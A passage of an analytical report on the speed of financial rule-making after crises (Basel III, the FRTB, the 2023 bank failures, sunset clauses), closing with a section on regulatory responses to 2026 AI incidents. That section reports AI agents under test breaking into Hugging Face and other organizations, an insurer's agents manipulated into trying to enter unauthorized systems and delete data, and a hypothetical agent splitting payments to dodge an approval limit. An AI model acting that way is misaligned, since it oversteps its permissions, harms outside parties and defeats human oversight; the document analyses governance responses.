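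On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr, told the House Financial Services Committee that the Federal Reserve expected to finish the rules soon. Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reported for Reuters that she expected a vote by the end of the year. No final rule had appeared by 4 December. According to the European Commission, the March proposal also did not make clear when the rules would first apply, so even a December vote might not bring them into force soon.

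Press figures for the effect on capital need to be read carefully. *Lazít a Fed* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian news report, said the March plan would cut capital requirements for the largest banks by about 5%, while the 2023 plan would have raised them by up to 20%. The 20% is an upper limit, so it doesn't show the effect on the average bank. The 5% makes sense only as the net effect of several changes. Bowman (2026), in *Capital Rules for the Real Economy*, said in March that she expected the Basel proposal alone to raise requirements slightly and the new surcharge to lower them by somewhat more. The reduction for other banks comes from a separate proposal. Gould (2026), in *Comptroller Gould Statement on Notice of Proposed Rulemakings*, estimated that this proposal would lower the binding minimums of the banks his agency supervises by 6.9% in total.

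### Fifteen years of interim rules

Where the replacement is not yet in force, the interim rules of July 2009 have lasted as follows:

| | 2009 rules in force | Replacement due | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 31 December 2011 | 1 January 2027 | 15 years |
| United Kingdom, standardised approach | 31 December 2011 | January 2027 | 15 years |
| United Kingdom, banks' own models | 31 December 2011 | January 2028 | 16 years |
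| United States | 1 January 2013 | No date | Nearly 14 years by December 2026 |

In the EU, the Basel 2.5 rules may still affect banks after they lapse. iason, a consultancy, describes the optional multiplier as a cap on increases relative to Basel 2.5. A bank that wants the cap has to keep calculating its Basel 2.5 requirement, which could determine its capital until the end of 2029. By then these interim rules would have affected European banks for 18 years, longer than the 1996 amendment they fixed.

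The EU will have taken almost exactly eight years to implement the FRTB, counting from the January 2019 text, compared with about two and a half years for the 2009 package. That will be more than 18 years after Lehman's failure. The FRTB is much more work for banks than the 2009 package because it requires new data, new desk structures and two sets of tests. But Canada and Japan implemented it in about five years, even with the pandemic, so technical difficulty explains only part of the EU's delay.

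### Waiting for the Americans

European governments were unwilling to apply the rules before the United States did, because swap dealers in Frankfurt and New York compete for the same customers. If a set of trades needs €12 million of capital in Frankfurt and €8 million in New York, and shareholders want a 10% return, the Frankfurt dealer must earn €400,000 more a year on those trades. Customers can easily take such business elsewhere. The European Commission argued that countries had adopted the FRTB on the premise that they would apply similar rules at similar times.

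The EU's actions support this explanation. It postponed only the part of the package that covers trading that can move between countries, and applied the rest in January 2025 without waiting for the United States. If general reluctance had been the main cause of the delay, the loan rules should have been delayed just as long.

The EU and the United Kingdom delayed because of the United States, and Canada froze its output floor because of the others, but none of them could make the United States act. The EU's 2026 act also relaxes the content of the rules, repeatedly citing similar relaxations abroad as justification. Some of these changes correct real faults, such as a test that sound models fail. But the overall multiplier's stated purpose is to offset increases in capital requirements, including increases the Basel Committee intended.

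### Lobbying, lawsuits and an election

American banks lobbied hard against the 2023 plan, and their trade groups signalled that they might sue over a final version. They also had allies outside banking. The Real Estate Roundtable's *Regulators Signal Capital Relief as House Hearing Sharpens Focus on Bank Requirements* (2025) describes a coalition of business organisations that urged regulators to support lending and investment, and a senator's letter about the cost of hedging products. In December 2025 nearly all Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee asked the agencies not to restrict credit unnecessarily. Andy Barr, the Republican who chaired one of its subcommittees, said that both parties had criticised the earlier plan, according to the ABA Banking Journal, which belongs to the banks' own association. Opposition from borrowers as well as lenders made the plan harder to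 defend.

Banks were still asking for changes in December 2026. One dispute is over credit lines that a bank may cancel at any time, such as unused credit-card limits. Banks currently hold no capital against them. The proposal would count 10% of the unused amount, so $100 of unused limit would be treated much like a $10 loan. Portfolio reported that banks told regulators they might have to offer less credit. The regulators replied that a bank might not cancel the lines when markets were under stress. The regulators have the better argument, because a bank that cuts off its customers in a crisis may lose them for good.

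Lawsuits from both banks and supporters of stricter regulation have put pressure on the Federal Reserve. Hill (2026), in *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*, reported that banking groups dropped a lawsuit over the Federal Reserve's stress tests on 3 December 2026, after it gave the industry more influence over the process. The suit may not have caused the change, since the Federal Reserve's new leadership wanted to revise the tests anyway. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, has also sued, accusing Bowman of secretly meeting heads of large banks to shape the capital rules. Perera (2026), in *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*, reported that the Federal Reserve wants the case dismissed because the rules are still pending. The accusation is unproven, but the suit suggests that a final rule will face challenges whatever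 its content.

The November 2024 election probably mattered more than any lawsuit. Bowman, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, had voted against the 2023 proposal, and she took charge of replacing it after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The Basel Committee finished the FRTB in Trump's first term, the agencies proposed it under Joe Biden, and they withdrew and rewrote it in Trump's second. The rule would have been much harder to rewrite if it had taken effect in 2019.

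### Memory, and a bank failure that did not help

Bankers and officials who lived through 2008 have retired, and voters have other worries. Fading memory of the crisis is a plausible cause of the delay, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other causes because the political climate and agency leadership changed over the same years.

In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender with over $200 billion in assets, failed within days when depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The agencies published their proposal four months later and extended it to banks of that size. The plan still collapsed, despite following such a visible failure. Silicon Valley Bank had lost money on government-backed bonds when interest rates rose, which had little to do with trading desks or the output floor, so opponents could fairly ask why its failure called for these particular rules. A new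 crisis seems to help a pending rule only if people can see that the rule would have prevented it.

### The regulators' case for revising

Bowman argued in March that capital requirements had risen beyond what the risks justified. Her strongest example is that the largest American banks must calculate their capital ratios twice, once with standardised weights and once with their own models. Each calculation needs staff, data and supervision. Dropping one saves money with little loss of safety, provided that the other requires enough capital.

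She also pointed to overlap with the annual stress tests, which already make banks hold capital against trading losses and operational failures. The FRTB and the new operational-risk charge would raise requirements for the same risks, so the Federal Reserve planned to lower those parts of the stress tests and leave the total roughly unchanged. Removing this double counting is reasonable, but it means the new market-risk charge will add less capital than the figures for that charge alone suggest.

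The Federal Reserve introduced its surcharge on the largest banks in 2015 with coefficients that it promised to review regularly, but it had not completed a review by 2026. Surcharges rose with economic growth and inflation, even when a bank's share of the economy stayed much the same. According to Bowman, the component for short-term funding had grown to about 30% of the surcharge, above the intended 20%.

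Bowman's argument that high capital requirements push lending out of banks is harder to assess. Mortgage lending and servicing have moved to less regulated companies over the past 15 years, and the proposals would reduce the capital banks need for both. But she did not estimate how much capital rules had contributed to the shift. Nonbank lenders also grew because of better technology and because banks faced large legal penalties over old mortgages.

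The proposals would tighten some requirements while loosening others. Large banks outside the top group would have to include unrealised gains and losses on available-for-sale bonds in their capital, with the change phased in over five years. Losses of this kind helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank. Bowman also maintained that requirements would stay above those in the 2019 rules.

These are good reasons to change the 2017 and 2019 texts, but weaker reasons to leave the 2009 rules in place during the debate, because the 2009 rules contain more duplication than their replacement. Bowman herself called implementation of Basel III for the largest banks "long overdue".

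## What made agreement fast, and whether the fast rules were good ones

Agreement took 16 days in the fastest of the seven financial cases and more than ten years in the slowest.

| Case | Triggering event | Final text | Promised start | Actual start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral of the last part of Basel III | 11 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 (16 days) | January 2023, for the postponed standards | Most of them: Canada 2023, EU January 2025; US, no final rule |
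| Accounting reclassification | 15 September 2008 | 13 October 2008 (28 days) | 1 July 2008, backdated | EU, 17 October 2008 |
| G20 action plan | 15 September 2008 | 15 November 2008 (61 days) | 31 March 2009, for 28 tasks | Many tasks by March 2009, at least two late |
| July 2009 market-risk rules | 15 September 2008 | 13 July 2009 (301 days) | 31 December 2010 | EU, 31 December 2011; US, 1 January 2013 |
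| Derivatives promise (clearing) | 15 September 2008 | 25 September 2009 (375 days) | End of 2012 | US, March 2013; EU, June 2016 |
| Basel III capital minimums | 15 September 2008 | 16 December 2010 (27 months) | January 2013 | EU and US, January 2014 |
| FRTB | 15 September 2008 | January 2019 (over 10 years; first version January 2016) | January 2022 | Canada and Japan, 2024; EU, due January 2027; US, no final rule |

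Two of these texts contained no detailed rules. The G20 action plan was a list of tasks, and the derivatives promise was a few sentences long. Two others relaxed a rule or a date. The July 2009 package was therefore the only set of detailed, stricter rules that regulators finished within a year of the triggering event.

### Six possible causes

Seven cases are too few to determine how much each of six causes mattered, especially since several causes usually appear together. They can still show where agreement was slow even though a cause was present, or fast even though it was absent.

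Regulators often had a draft before the crisis. About 20 of the 28 urgent tasks in the G20 plan continued earlier recommendations of the Financial Stability Forum, and the charge for defaults in the July 2009 package went back to a 2005 agreement. Stressed VaR and the accounting amendment had no published draft when Lehman failed, but their drafters had working rules to copy. Stressed VaR reused models that banks already ran, and the IASB borrowed from the American rule. An existing draft or working rule explains the speed of most of the fast texts, but it does not guarantee speed. The Basel Committee published three drafts of the FRTB and still needed more than seven years after Lehman failed to reach a first final version.

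A standing body with a mandate handled every fast text that contained rules, so governments did not have to argue about membership or procedure before work began. But the Basel Committee, one of these bodies, also spent five years on Basel II. Such a body therefore looks close to necessary for speed, but far from sufficient. The derivatives reforms suggest that national rules are also more likely to conflict without one. No single committee wrote a common clearing rule, and the American and European laws conflicted. The Basel Committee and IOSCO drafted the margin rules together, which led to broadly compatible national versions.

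Leaders' deadlines explain the action plan and probably explain why the Basel III ratios were ready by the end of 2010, but they do not explain the two fastest cases. In October 2008, European finance ministers pressed the IASB because banks were about to report third-quarter results, and in March 2020 central bankers and supervisors moved the Basel III dates themselves. The deadlines for derivatives and the Doha trade talks failed. Deadlines seem to work when the officials given them can finish the job themselves, and to fail when those officials need a parliament to act or when governments still disagree about the substance.

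Negotiators reached agreement on Basel III partly by compromising on the timetable and allowing long transitions. Extra time is an attractive concession because it leaves the content of a rule intact, although it also lets opponents wait for a friendlier government. But agreement on the FRTB was slow even though it also gave banks several years to prepare, and the accounting amendment had no transition period.

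Speed depended more clearly on whether a change loosened or tightened the rules. The two fastest decisions both eased the rules for banks, but both texts were also short, which could explain their speed equally well. The accounting correction of November 2008 helps separate the two explanations because it was even shorter but restrictive. The European Commission took more than nine months to endorse it, compared with two days for the change it corrected. This is the closest thing to an experiment in the record, but it is only one pair of decisions, and no reporting deadline was forcing the second.

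Loosening financial rules is not always fast. In March 2026, American regulators proposed capital rules that would, on balance, lower requirements for the largest banks, but they still had not issued a final rule in December. Tightening can be quick when banks are in disgrace, and the principles on bankers' pay took only a little over six months.

Agreement among the main financial centres is hard to test because the usual evidence for it is the text they agreed. For Basel III, evidence from before the decision shows that they disagreed. Germany withheld its approval in July 2010, but the final text still appeared five months later. National positions of this kind often follow those of large domestic banks. *The political economy of financial regulation* used leaked voting records from the Basel II and III negotiations, checked against regulators' speeches, and found that the probability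 of a regulator opposing an initiative rose by 30% if the country's leading bank opposed it.

Disagreement between financial centres explains how long countries took to implement the rules much better than how long they took to agree on them. The United States and the EU argued over clearing houses until 2016, and the EU and the United Kingdom delayed the FRTB because the United States had not adopted it. Negotiators under pressure can postpone a dispute, often until each country writes the rules into its own law.

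An existing committee agreed both the July 2009 package and Basel III. It had older rules to adapt, heads of government were pressing it to act, and the start dates were some way off. All this evidence comes from crises after which regulators did act.

### The bank failures of March 2023

Between 8 and 19 March 2023, authorities closed or rescued four banks with total assets of about $900 billion. A fifth bank, with assets of about $230 billion, closed on 1 May. The Basel Committee's *Report on the 2023 banking turmoil* (2023) calls this the most significant system-wide banking stress since the 2008 crisis.

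Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, mainly on deposits from technology companies and their investors. Most of the deposits were above the insured limit, and the bank put them largely into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion in capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw more than $100 billion on 10 March. The Californian regulator closed the bank that day.

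Credit Suisse, which was on the list of the world's most important banks, declined more slowly. Its net stable funding ratio rose from 126% to 136% in the year to September 2022, and it never reported a ratio below the 100% minimum before the Swiss authorities arranged its rescue.

The Committee questioned several of its own rules. The liquidity coverage ratio is based on a month of stress, but customers can now empty a bank in two days. Losses on bonds that a bank plans to hold to maturity do not reduce its capital until it has to sell them. The Committee also questioned the debt-like securities that count toward tier 1 capital, because Credit Suisse kept paying interest on them through several quarters of losses.

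The report sets out opposing views on most of these questions and does not choose between them. Some regulators thought capital should reflect losses on bonds held to maturity, since a bank in trouble may have to sell them. Others answered that this would make capital rise and fall with interest rates, and that supervisors could already see the losses. The Committee wrote that the discussion was "not an indication of planned revisions" to its framework.

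The Committee's members discussed the American failures on 14 March 2023, four days after SVB closed, and again on 24 and 25 March, but their report took until October. The Committee had published the new market-risk rules 301 days after Lehman failed, whereas 301 days after SVB failed, in early January 2024, it had a list of questions and a plan for further analysis. It published a second report in October 2024 (Beams, *Gaping holes in banking regulatory system*, 2024). Neither report was a new standard. The Financial Stability Board separately compared the authorities' handling of the failed banks with standards it had adopted in 2011, JD Supra reported. In March 2026 the Bank for International Settlements was still publishing summaries of what supervisors could learn, such as the FSI's *Lessons from the 2023 banking turmoil* (2026).

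National change has been limited too. Switzerland's tougher liquidity rules, which apply surcharges to individual banks, took effect in July 2022, before the failures. The banks had until the start of 2024 to comply. In the United States, the proposal to make more large banks count bond losses was still not final in December 2026.

The Committee had reasonable grounds for restraint. It put most of the blame on bank managers and supervisors. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks. Many of the failed banks were not subject to the full Basel III rules, so a new international text might not have applied to them. The Committee preferred that countries finish implementing the rules they had already agreed. Public support also calmed depositors fairly quickly, and G20 leaders gave the Committee no list of tasks like the one they issued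 in Washington in November 2008.

All the crises that led to reform involved a visible failure and a standing committee, but so did the crisis of March 2023, which led to reports rather than rules. Studying only the crises that led to reform would therefore make those two conditions look sufficient for fast rules. In 2023 there were no leaders' deadlines and no broad agreement on the cause, so these are stronger candidates for what made agreement fast. But the 2023 crisis was also much smaller than the one in 2008, and one extra case is not enough to tell which difference mattered. A proper test would start with a list of bank failures chosen without regard to what followed them.

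Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, compared crisis and non-crisis periods in the United States. Romano (2024) found that financial legislation is associated with crises and that laws passed after crises affect regulation differently from laws passed in calm times. Her "iron law" holds that Congress invariably legislates after a financial crisis and that the legislation increases regulation. The economist Trebbi (2024), in *Discussion of "Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law"*, remarked that this set a high bar. An international version of the law would fail, because the Basel Committee responded to the largest banking crisis in 15 years with analysis rather than new rules.

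### How scholars judged the response to 2008

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, gave the most favourable verdict, that "the system worked". He judged the response by economic outcomes, the policies that governments and international bodies produced, and whether those bodies held up. He compared it with the Great Depression. World share prices and house prices fell further in the first ten months of the 2008 recession than in the first ten months of the Depression, yet governments avoided a trade war and kept the world economy open. The Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank that published his working paper, included the new financial rules in its summary of his evidence.

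The speed of agreement supports Drezner's view of what regulators produced. But his journal article, *The System Worked*, appeared online on 29 December 2013, days before the EU and the United States brought the Basel III capital minimums into force and more than two years before the EU required banks to clear any swaps. So he could measure what governments had agreed but little of what they would apply. He claimed success mainly for the acute phase of the crisis, and his claim is sound for that phase.

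Eric Helleiner of the University of Waterloo came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Status Quo Crisis* (2014), arguing that global financial governance had seen more continuity than transformation. Many analysts had expected reform on the scale of the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, which designed the postwar financial order. The Financial Stability Board supports Helleiner's argument, since it inherited much of its agenda from its predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, and still cannot compel a member to do anything. Bank capital fits his argument less well, because the largest banks' common equity ratios rose steeply between 2009 and 2013.

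In *Great Expectations, Slow Transformations* (2013), Manuela Moschella and Eleni Tsingou asked why reform came in small steps when conditions seemed right for large ones. They pointed to frictions within the institutions of global finance, which affect both the people pushing for change and those able to block it. The July 2009 package was one such small step, since it added charges to the old formula and left the redesign for later. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, after the crisis regulators quickly embraced the idea of watching the whole financial system and not only single banks, but five years later Basel III still relied on VaR models.

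The Committee eventually replaced VaR with expected shortfall for calculating capital, so small steps can add up to a large change in the written rules. In the EU, however, VaR will determine market-risk capital until the end of 2026. Each country's legislature and regulators can block or delay putting the standard into force, which gives opponents many more opportunities than they had in Basel.

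Other scholars have asked how much influence banks had. Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture*, used archives and interviews to study the making of Basel II. He found that lobbyists had unprecedented access but not always influence, and that where they had influence, the rules sometimes became stricter. Ranjit Lall puts more weight on timing, arguing that those who reach the drafters early can shape the basic design, while latecomers argue over details. Lall (2015) examined the interests and lobbying strategies of those affected by the Basel Committee's rules. *Bank Lobbying* (Igan and Lambert 2019), a wider survey for the IMF, found the evidence consistent with regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the firms they oversee.

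Young's findings fit the main decisions of 2009 and 2010. Banks forecast that Basel III would cause heavy economic losses, but they still had to accept much higher common equity requirements. Capture is a more plausible explanation for the dates and exceptions, such as the eight-year transition, the easier liquidity ratio of January 2013 and the special treatment of correlation trading, which appeared late in the drafting of the 2009 rules. Even on correlation trading, dealers had a reasonable argument about hedging. Commain (2022) compared the finished Basel III with its original ambitions and found that lobbying succeeded only when circumstances favoured it.

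Lall's argument about timing suggests that a rushed procedure favours groups that are already organised. In October 2008 the banks had made their case to ministers before the IASB had written anything. Investors, who mostly disliked the change, never saw a draft to comment on.

### Should rules written in a crisis expire?

Romano argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014) that crises produce bad rules. The argument starts with a legislator who wants to win the next election. The press and the public demand action, and doing something is easier to explain than waiting. But nobody yet knows what caused the crisis, so legislators turn to existing proposals, often written for a different problem. Finance then changes in response to the new law, which makes the law's effects hard to predict. Repeal is difficult because the American system gives many people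 a chance to block it. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) describes this as a theory of populist panic, but most of the argument would also apply to a calm legislator facing an election.

Her main examples are two American laws, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from one expensive audit requirement in Sarbanes-Oxley. Dodd-Frank ordered regulators to write about 400 rules and 87 studies, and by its first anniversary they had missed 104 deadlines. She also notes that Dodd-Frank is 848 pages long, against 31 for the Federal Reserve Act of 1913, but length is better evidence of complexity than of quality.

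Romano applies the criticism to the Basel accords as well. The accords gave low risk weights to mortgages and government bonds. Banks around the world therefore had a reason to hold the same assets, and a fall in the value of American mortgages became a global crisis. But central bankers had written those rules over years, with expert staff and little attention from the press, which weakens part of Romano's case. She concludes that the underlying problems are political bargaining and uncertainty about how finance will develop. One bargain let banks count three doubtful assets as core capital. Japan wanted tax credits to count, the United States wanted the rights to service mortgages, and France and Germany wanted minority stakes in other financial firms. Basel III kept all three, each up to 10%.

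Waiting is not much of a remedy for bad rules, because careful drafting over many years can produce them too. Basel II and the FRTB were both slow, yet Basel II failed its first serious test and the FRTB needed recalibration. The Basel III capital rules came faster and did well in the Basel Committee's later evaluation. The Committee also believes they prevented a worse crisis in 2023, though it was judging its own work. In these cases, speed did harm because drafters skipped particular steps. The IASB did not consult in October 2008 and made a mistake in its transition rules, and the Basel Committee set the 2009 numbers before it published the impact study.

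Romano proposes a sunset clause, under which a crisis law would lapse after five or six years unless the legislature passed it again. By then people would understand the crisis better and could see what the law had done. To keep the review from becoming a formality, she would have Congress and the president appoint a panel of independent experts, with its own budget and criteria written into the law. If congressional committees did not act on the panel's recommendation, it would go to a vote automatically. Romano also wants regulators to be able to grant exemptions and try different approaches on a small scale. In the 1970s, 35 American states adopted sunset laws for their agencies. Reviews of those laws were mostly favourable, although no major agency closed as a result.

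John Coffee of Columbia Law School sees the same pattern but draws the opposite lesson. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee 2012), he notes that investors are numerous, scattered and badly organised, while financial firms are few and rich. A crisis interrupts the firms' advantage because it gives ambitious politicians a reason to organise everyone else. An Atlanta Fed article likewise says that strict financial laws are rare partly because voters take little interest in ordinary times. Once the crisis passes, Coffee argues, the industry regains its influence, and regulators apply the law half-heartedly until legislators start to repeal it. He calls this the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Rules against systemic risk (the danger that one firm's failure will bring down others) are weakened most, because limits on lending may lead to job losses and even investors' usual representatives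 may side with the banks.

On this view, a law with an expiry date would come up for renewal when its supporters were weakest. Coffee also thinks that regulators correct most flaws in a crisis law fairly quickly, so there is little need for expiry, and that the greater danger is that nothing passes at all. By 2018 he had more evidence for his cycle, since American policy after 2012 had moved almost entirely toward deregulation, though he thought Europe was better protected from it (Coffee 2018).

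Romano answered that investors do have organised advocates, including unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers, who are active between crises too. Businesses also disagree among themselves, as large and small companies did over Sarbanes-Oxley. She saw a contradiction in Coffee's view that the industry dominates regulators after a crisis but that those regulators can be trusted to repair the law in the public interest. She argued that a sunset review, with hearings and press coverage, would be harder for one side to control.

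That reply is strong against Coffee's faith in quiet correction, but it is weaker on timing, because few people may pay attention to a public hearing six years after a crisis. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2020) takes a third position, that the usual way of making financial rules is too slow and deliberative for a system that changes so fast. It reports that the British rulebook grew from about 400,000 words in 2007 to more than 720,000 in the following decade, which also fits Romano's argument.

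### The July 2009 rules as a test

The market-risk rules of July 2009 match most of Romano's description. The Committee built them largely from existing parts, with little information about their effect. They have proved very hard to remove, despite their double counting.

Romano expects regulation to keep increasing because nobody can repeal the old rules, but these rules stayed for a different reason. The Committee admitted their faults and wrote a replacement with higher requirements, and much of the resistance since then has been to that increase. Banks and governments kept the clumsy rules partly because the better ones were stricter, or because competitors abroad had not adopted them.

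Coffee's theory explains this resistance well. The Committee raised market-risk requirements sharply while the losses were fresh, then conceded a one-year delay and a low floor for correlation trading. More recently, the European Commission has proposed a multiplier that would cancel any increase from the replacement rules, which makes Europe look less protected than Coffee thought in 2018. But stressed VaR, the centre of the 2009 package, survived. Coffee's other prediction, that regulators soon remove the flaws in crisis rules, did badly, because the double counting has been in the rules from the start.

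If the rules had carried Romano's expiry date, six years after each jurisdiction adopted them, the European directive of November 2010 would have lapsed in November 2016 and the American rule of June 2012 in June 2018. On both dates the replacement was only a Basel text that still needed correction. Without renewal, banks would have gone back to something like the 1996 formula, which required far less capital for market risk. Legislators and regulators might well have renewed the rules, as Congress has repeatedly done with the derivatives regulator it created in 1974. But anyone who wanted weaker rules could have demanded concessions in return for agreeing, which is the danger Coffee had in mind.

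An expiry date helps whoever prefers the rule that returns when the current one lapses. The American exclusion of Treasury securities from the leverage ratio was a relaxation, so its expiry brought back the stricter rule, the opposite of what happened in the 2009 example. Expiry dates are therefore a good safeguard for emergency relief but risky for emergency tightening, unless legislators decide in advance that something at least as strict will follow. A review without an expiry date avoids that risk, but it can leave interim rules in place for years. The Committee announced such a review of the trading rules in January 2009, and European banks were still using the interim rules in December 2026.

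## How governments and standard setters responded to the AI incidents of 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little human supervision. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. Governments could apply some AI laws they had already written. The two main responses that began afterwards, a channel between the United States and China and an accord between the White House and six companies, have no legal force.

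### Dating the failure

The best starting date is 16 July, when the attack became public. Starting from the first day of the attack or from OpenAI's finding would change the count by at most five days.

Other incidents make the starting point less clear. The Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed the breaches on 30 July, after tests going back to April. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites, and another incident involved an Australian government portal. Some of these failures therefore happened before July, but officials could respond only to those they knew about.

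| Response | Agreed text | Days after 16 July | Promised start | Actual start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU enforcement powers over makers of general-purpose models | 2024 | Earlier text | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| California's frontier AI law | September 2025 | Earlier text | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | By April 2026 | Earlier text | 1 January 2027 | Not yet in effect |
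| US–China dialogue and incident channel | 25 September 2026 | 71 | Next exchange by November 2026 | Planned for Shenzhen in November, unconfirmed |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | 75 | No legal start date | Voluntary |
| FSB practices for financial firms | 15 October 2026, draft of 10 June | 91 | None | Voluntary |

### Laws that were already on the books

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Since August 2025 the Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Lawmakers had set that date two years earlier, and it fell 17 days after Hugging Face's disclosure. The Commission can now demand documents, test models, order companies to restrict or withdraw them, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.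 Makers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

The law is binding and has an enforcer, but it was not written for this kind of failure. It exempts testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. When an agent breaks out of a closed test and attacks a real company, lawyers could argue either way about whether the exemption applies.

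While these powers were taking effect, the EU postponed other duties. The Digital Omnibus, a law that entered into force on 27 July, delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's July report *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Lawmakers had negotiated the delay before the incident, so it does not show how they reacted.

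In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California makes large developers publish their safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, and developers were due to register with the state from November 2026, WXXI News reported in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). Each state's attorney general can seek fines under its law. The definition of an incident is a weak point. California's covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer, so an intrusion that injures nobody does not clearly qualify.

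### The FSB's guidance, from draft to final text

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which cannot compel its members, had begun work on AI well before July. It assessed the risks of AI to the financial system in 2017 and 2024. On 10 June 2026 it published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which sets out 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms. Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve chairs the FSB committee responsible for the work. The FSB prepared the draft on an accelerated timetable and promised the final report for October, as a contribution to the American G20 presidency.

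Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that regulators had already stepped up their warnings about AI after Anthropic released Mythos, a model that experts thought could make cyberattacks on banks more dangerous. In the FSB's June press release (2026), Ho Hern Shin of Singapore's central bank, who led the work, referred to "recent developments in frontier AI models", meaning the most capable ones. Financial firms were also adopting agents quickly. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of respondents from the sector reported using them, though more than half of those were only running pilots.

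The draft covers ordinary management as well as new risks. Four of its practices apply to the whole firm and include making the board responsible for AI and dividing duties clearly. The other eight cover individual AI systems, from the first risk assessment and the choice of model to data, testing, monitoring, cybersecurity and outside suppliers. Under the draft, large firms and firms that use AI in critical functions should do more than small ones.

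The draft singled out agents because they can act before anyone notices a mistake. It asked firms to limit what agents could do and to require human approval for high-risk actions, such as payments above a set amount. It also suggested that firms could adapt their personnel controls to agents, treating them as "synthetic employees".

The public had 42 days to comment on the FSB's draft. The FSB presented it at an online event on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Comments were due by 22 July, six days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack (FSB, 2026). Respondents included the American Bankers Association and the Association of German Banks. In a letter dated 21 July, the Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large financial firms, asked that the practices not become prescriptive (GFMA, 2026).

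In a more searching criticism, the AI Standards Lab pointed out that firms using different suppliers may still depend on models that fail in the same way. If ten banks buy fraud-detection systems from ten companies whose models share a blind spot, each bank can pass its own tests, but a single new type of fraud can get past all ten. The group suggested that supervisors might monitor for this across the sector, since no single bank can see it. It also questioned whether firms could keep enough skilled staff to supervise AI and take over when it failed, if those staff rarely did the work themselves.

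The FSB published the final guidance on 15 October, 127 days after the draft. The final text tightened the advice on agents (Reuters, in CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*). On 12 October, *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) had reported that the FSB was highlighting AI as a risk alongside private credit and volatile government bond markets.

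| Subject | Draft, 10 June | Final text, 15 October |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Required for high-risk actions | Firms should also set clear, risk-based triggers for seeking approval |
| Strength of oversight | Matched to risk, autonomy and complexity | More intensive oversight is "critical" in higher-risk uses |
| Comparison with staff | Firms may treat agents as "synthetic employees" | Removed, with a warning that agents "do not reason like humans" |

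The last change matters because controls designed for employees rely on people understanding what an instruction is for. A hypothetical bank lets an agent pay suppliers but requires approval for any payment above €10,000. If the agent splits a €45,000 invoice into five payments of €9,000, none of them needs approval. An employee would probably know that this defeats the purpose of the rule. The bank can prevent this by limiting the daily total for each supplier, but only if somebody thinks of it beforehand. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning from the final text, that an agent's capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. An approval limit that worked at first may need revision later.

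The FSB gave three reasons for strengthening this part: the comments on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and agents' particular risks and controls. CNA's report mentions the Hugging Face attack as background, not as one of the FSB's reasons. The FSB published the final report 85 days after the comment period ended, so the attack could have influenced the text. But the FSB's own evidence also supported stricter advice. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study from the final report about a large life insurer. The insurer's tests found that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. The comments are public, so researchers could at least check how many respondents asked for tighter oversight of agents and whether any cited the attack.

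The FSB expressly declined to create an international standard in its draft guidance, and DIGIT reports that the final practices are not binding standards either. Nobody is responsible for checking whether firms follow them, though the law firm Linklaters expects that supervisors may come to use them to judge whether firms meet existing duties (Linklaters, *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, 2026). Britain's Financial Conduct Authority took a similar approach four days after the final text appeared. It proposed no new rules but told firms that existing ones applied to AI (The National Law Review, *AI in UK Financial Services*, 2026). The authority had found that some firms deployed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them.

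The practices also let each firm set the important numbers, including the size of a payment that needs approval. They address firms that use AI, not the companies that develop it. Orrick (2026) noted that the draft was not designed to deal with risks from frontier models, although some of the practices would help firms respond to them. A bank that followed all 12 practices would be better protected against an attack like the one in July, but they would not have applied to OpenAI's test.

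### The channel between Washington and Beijing

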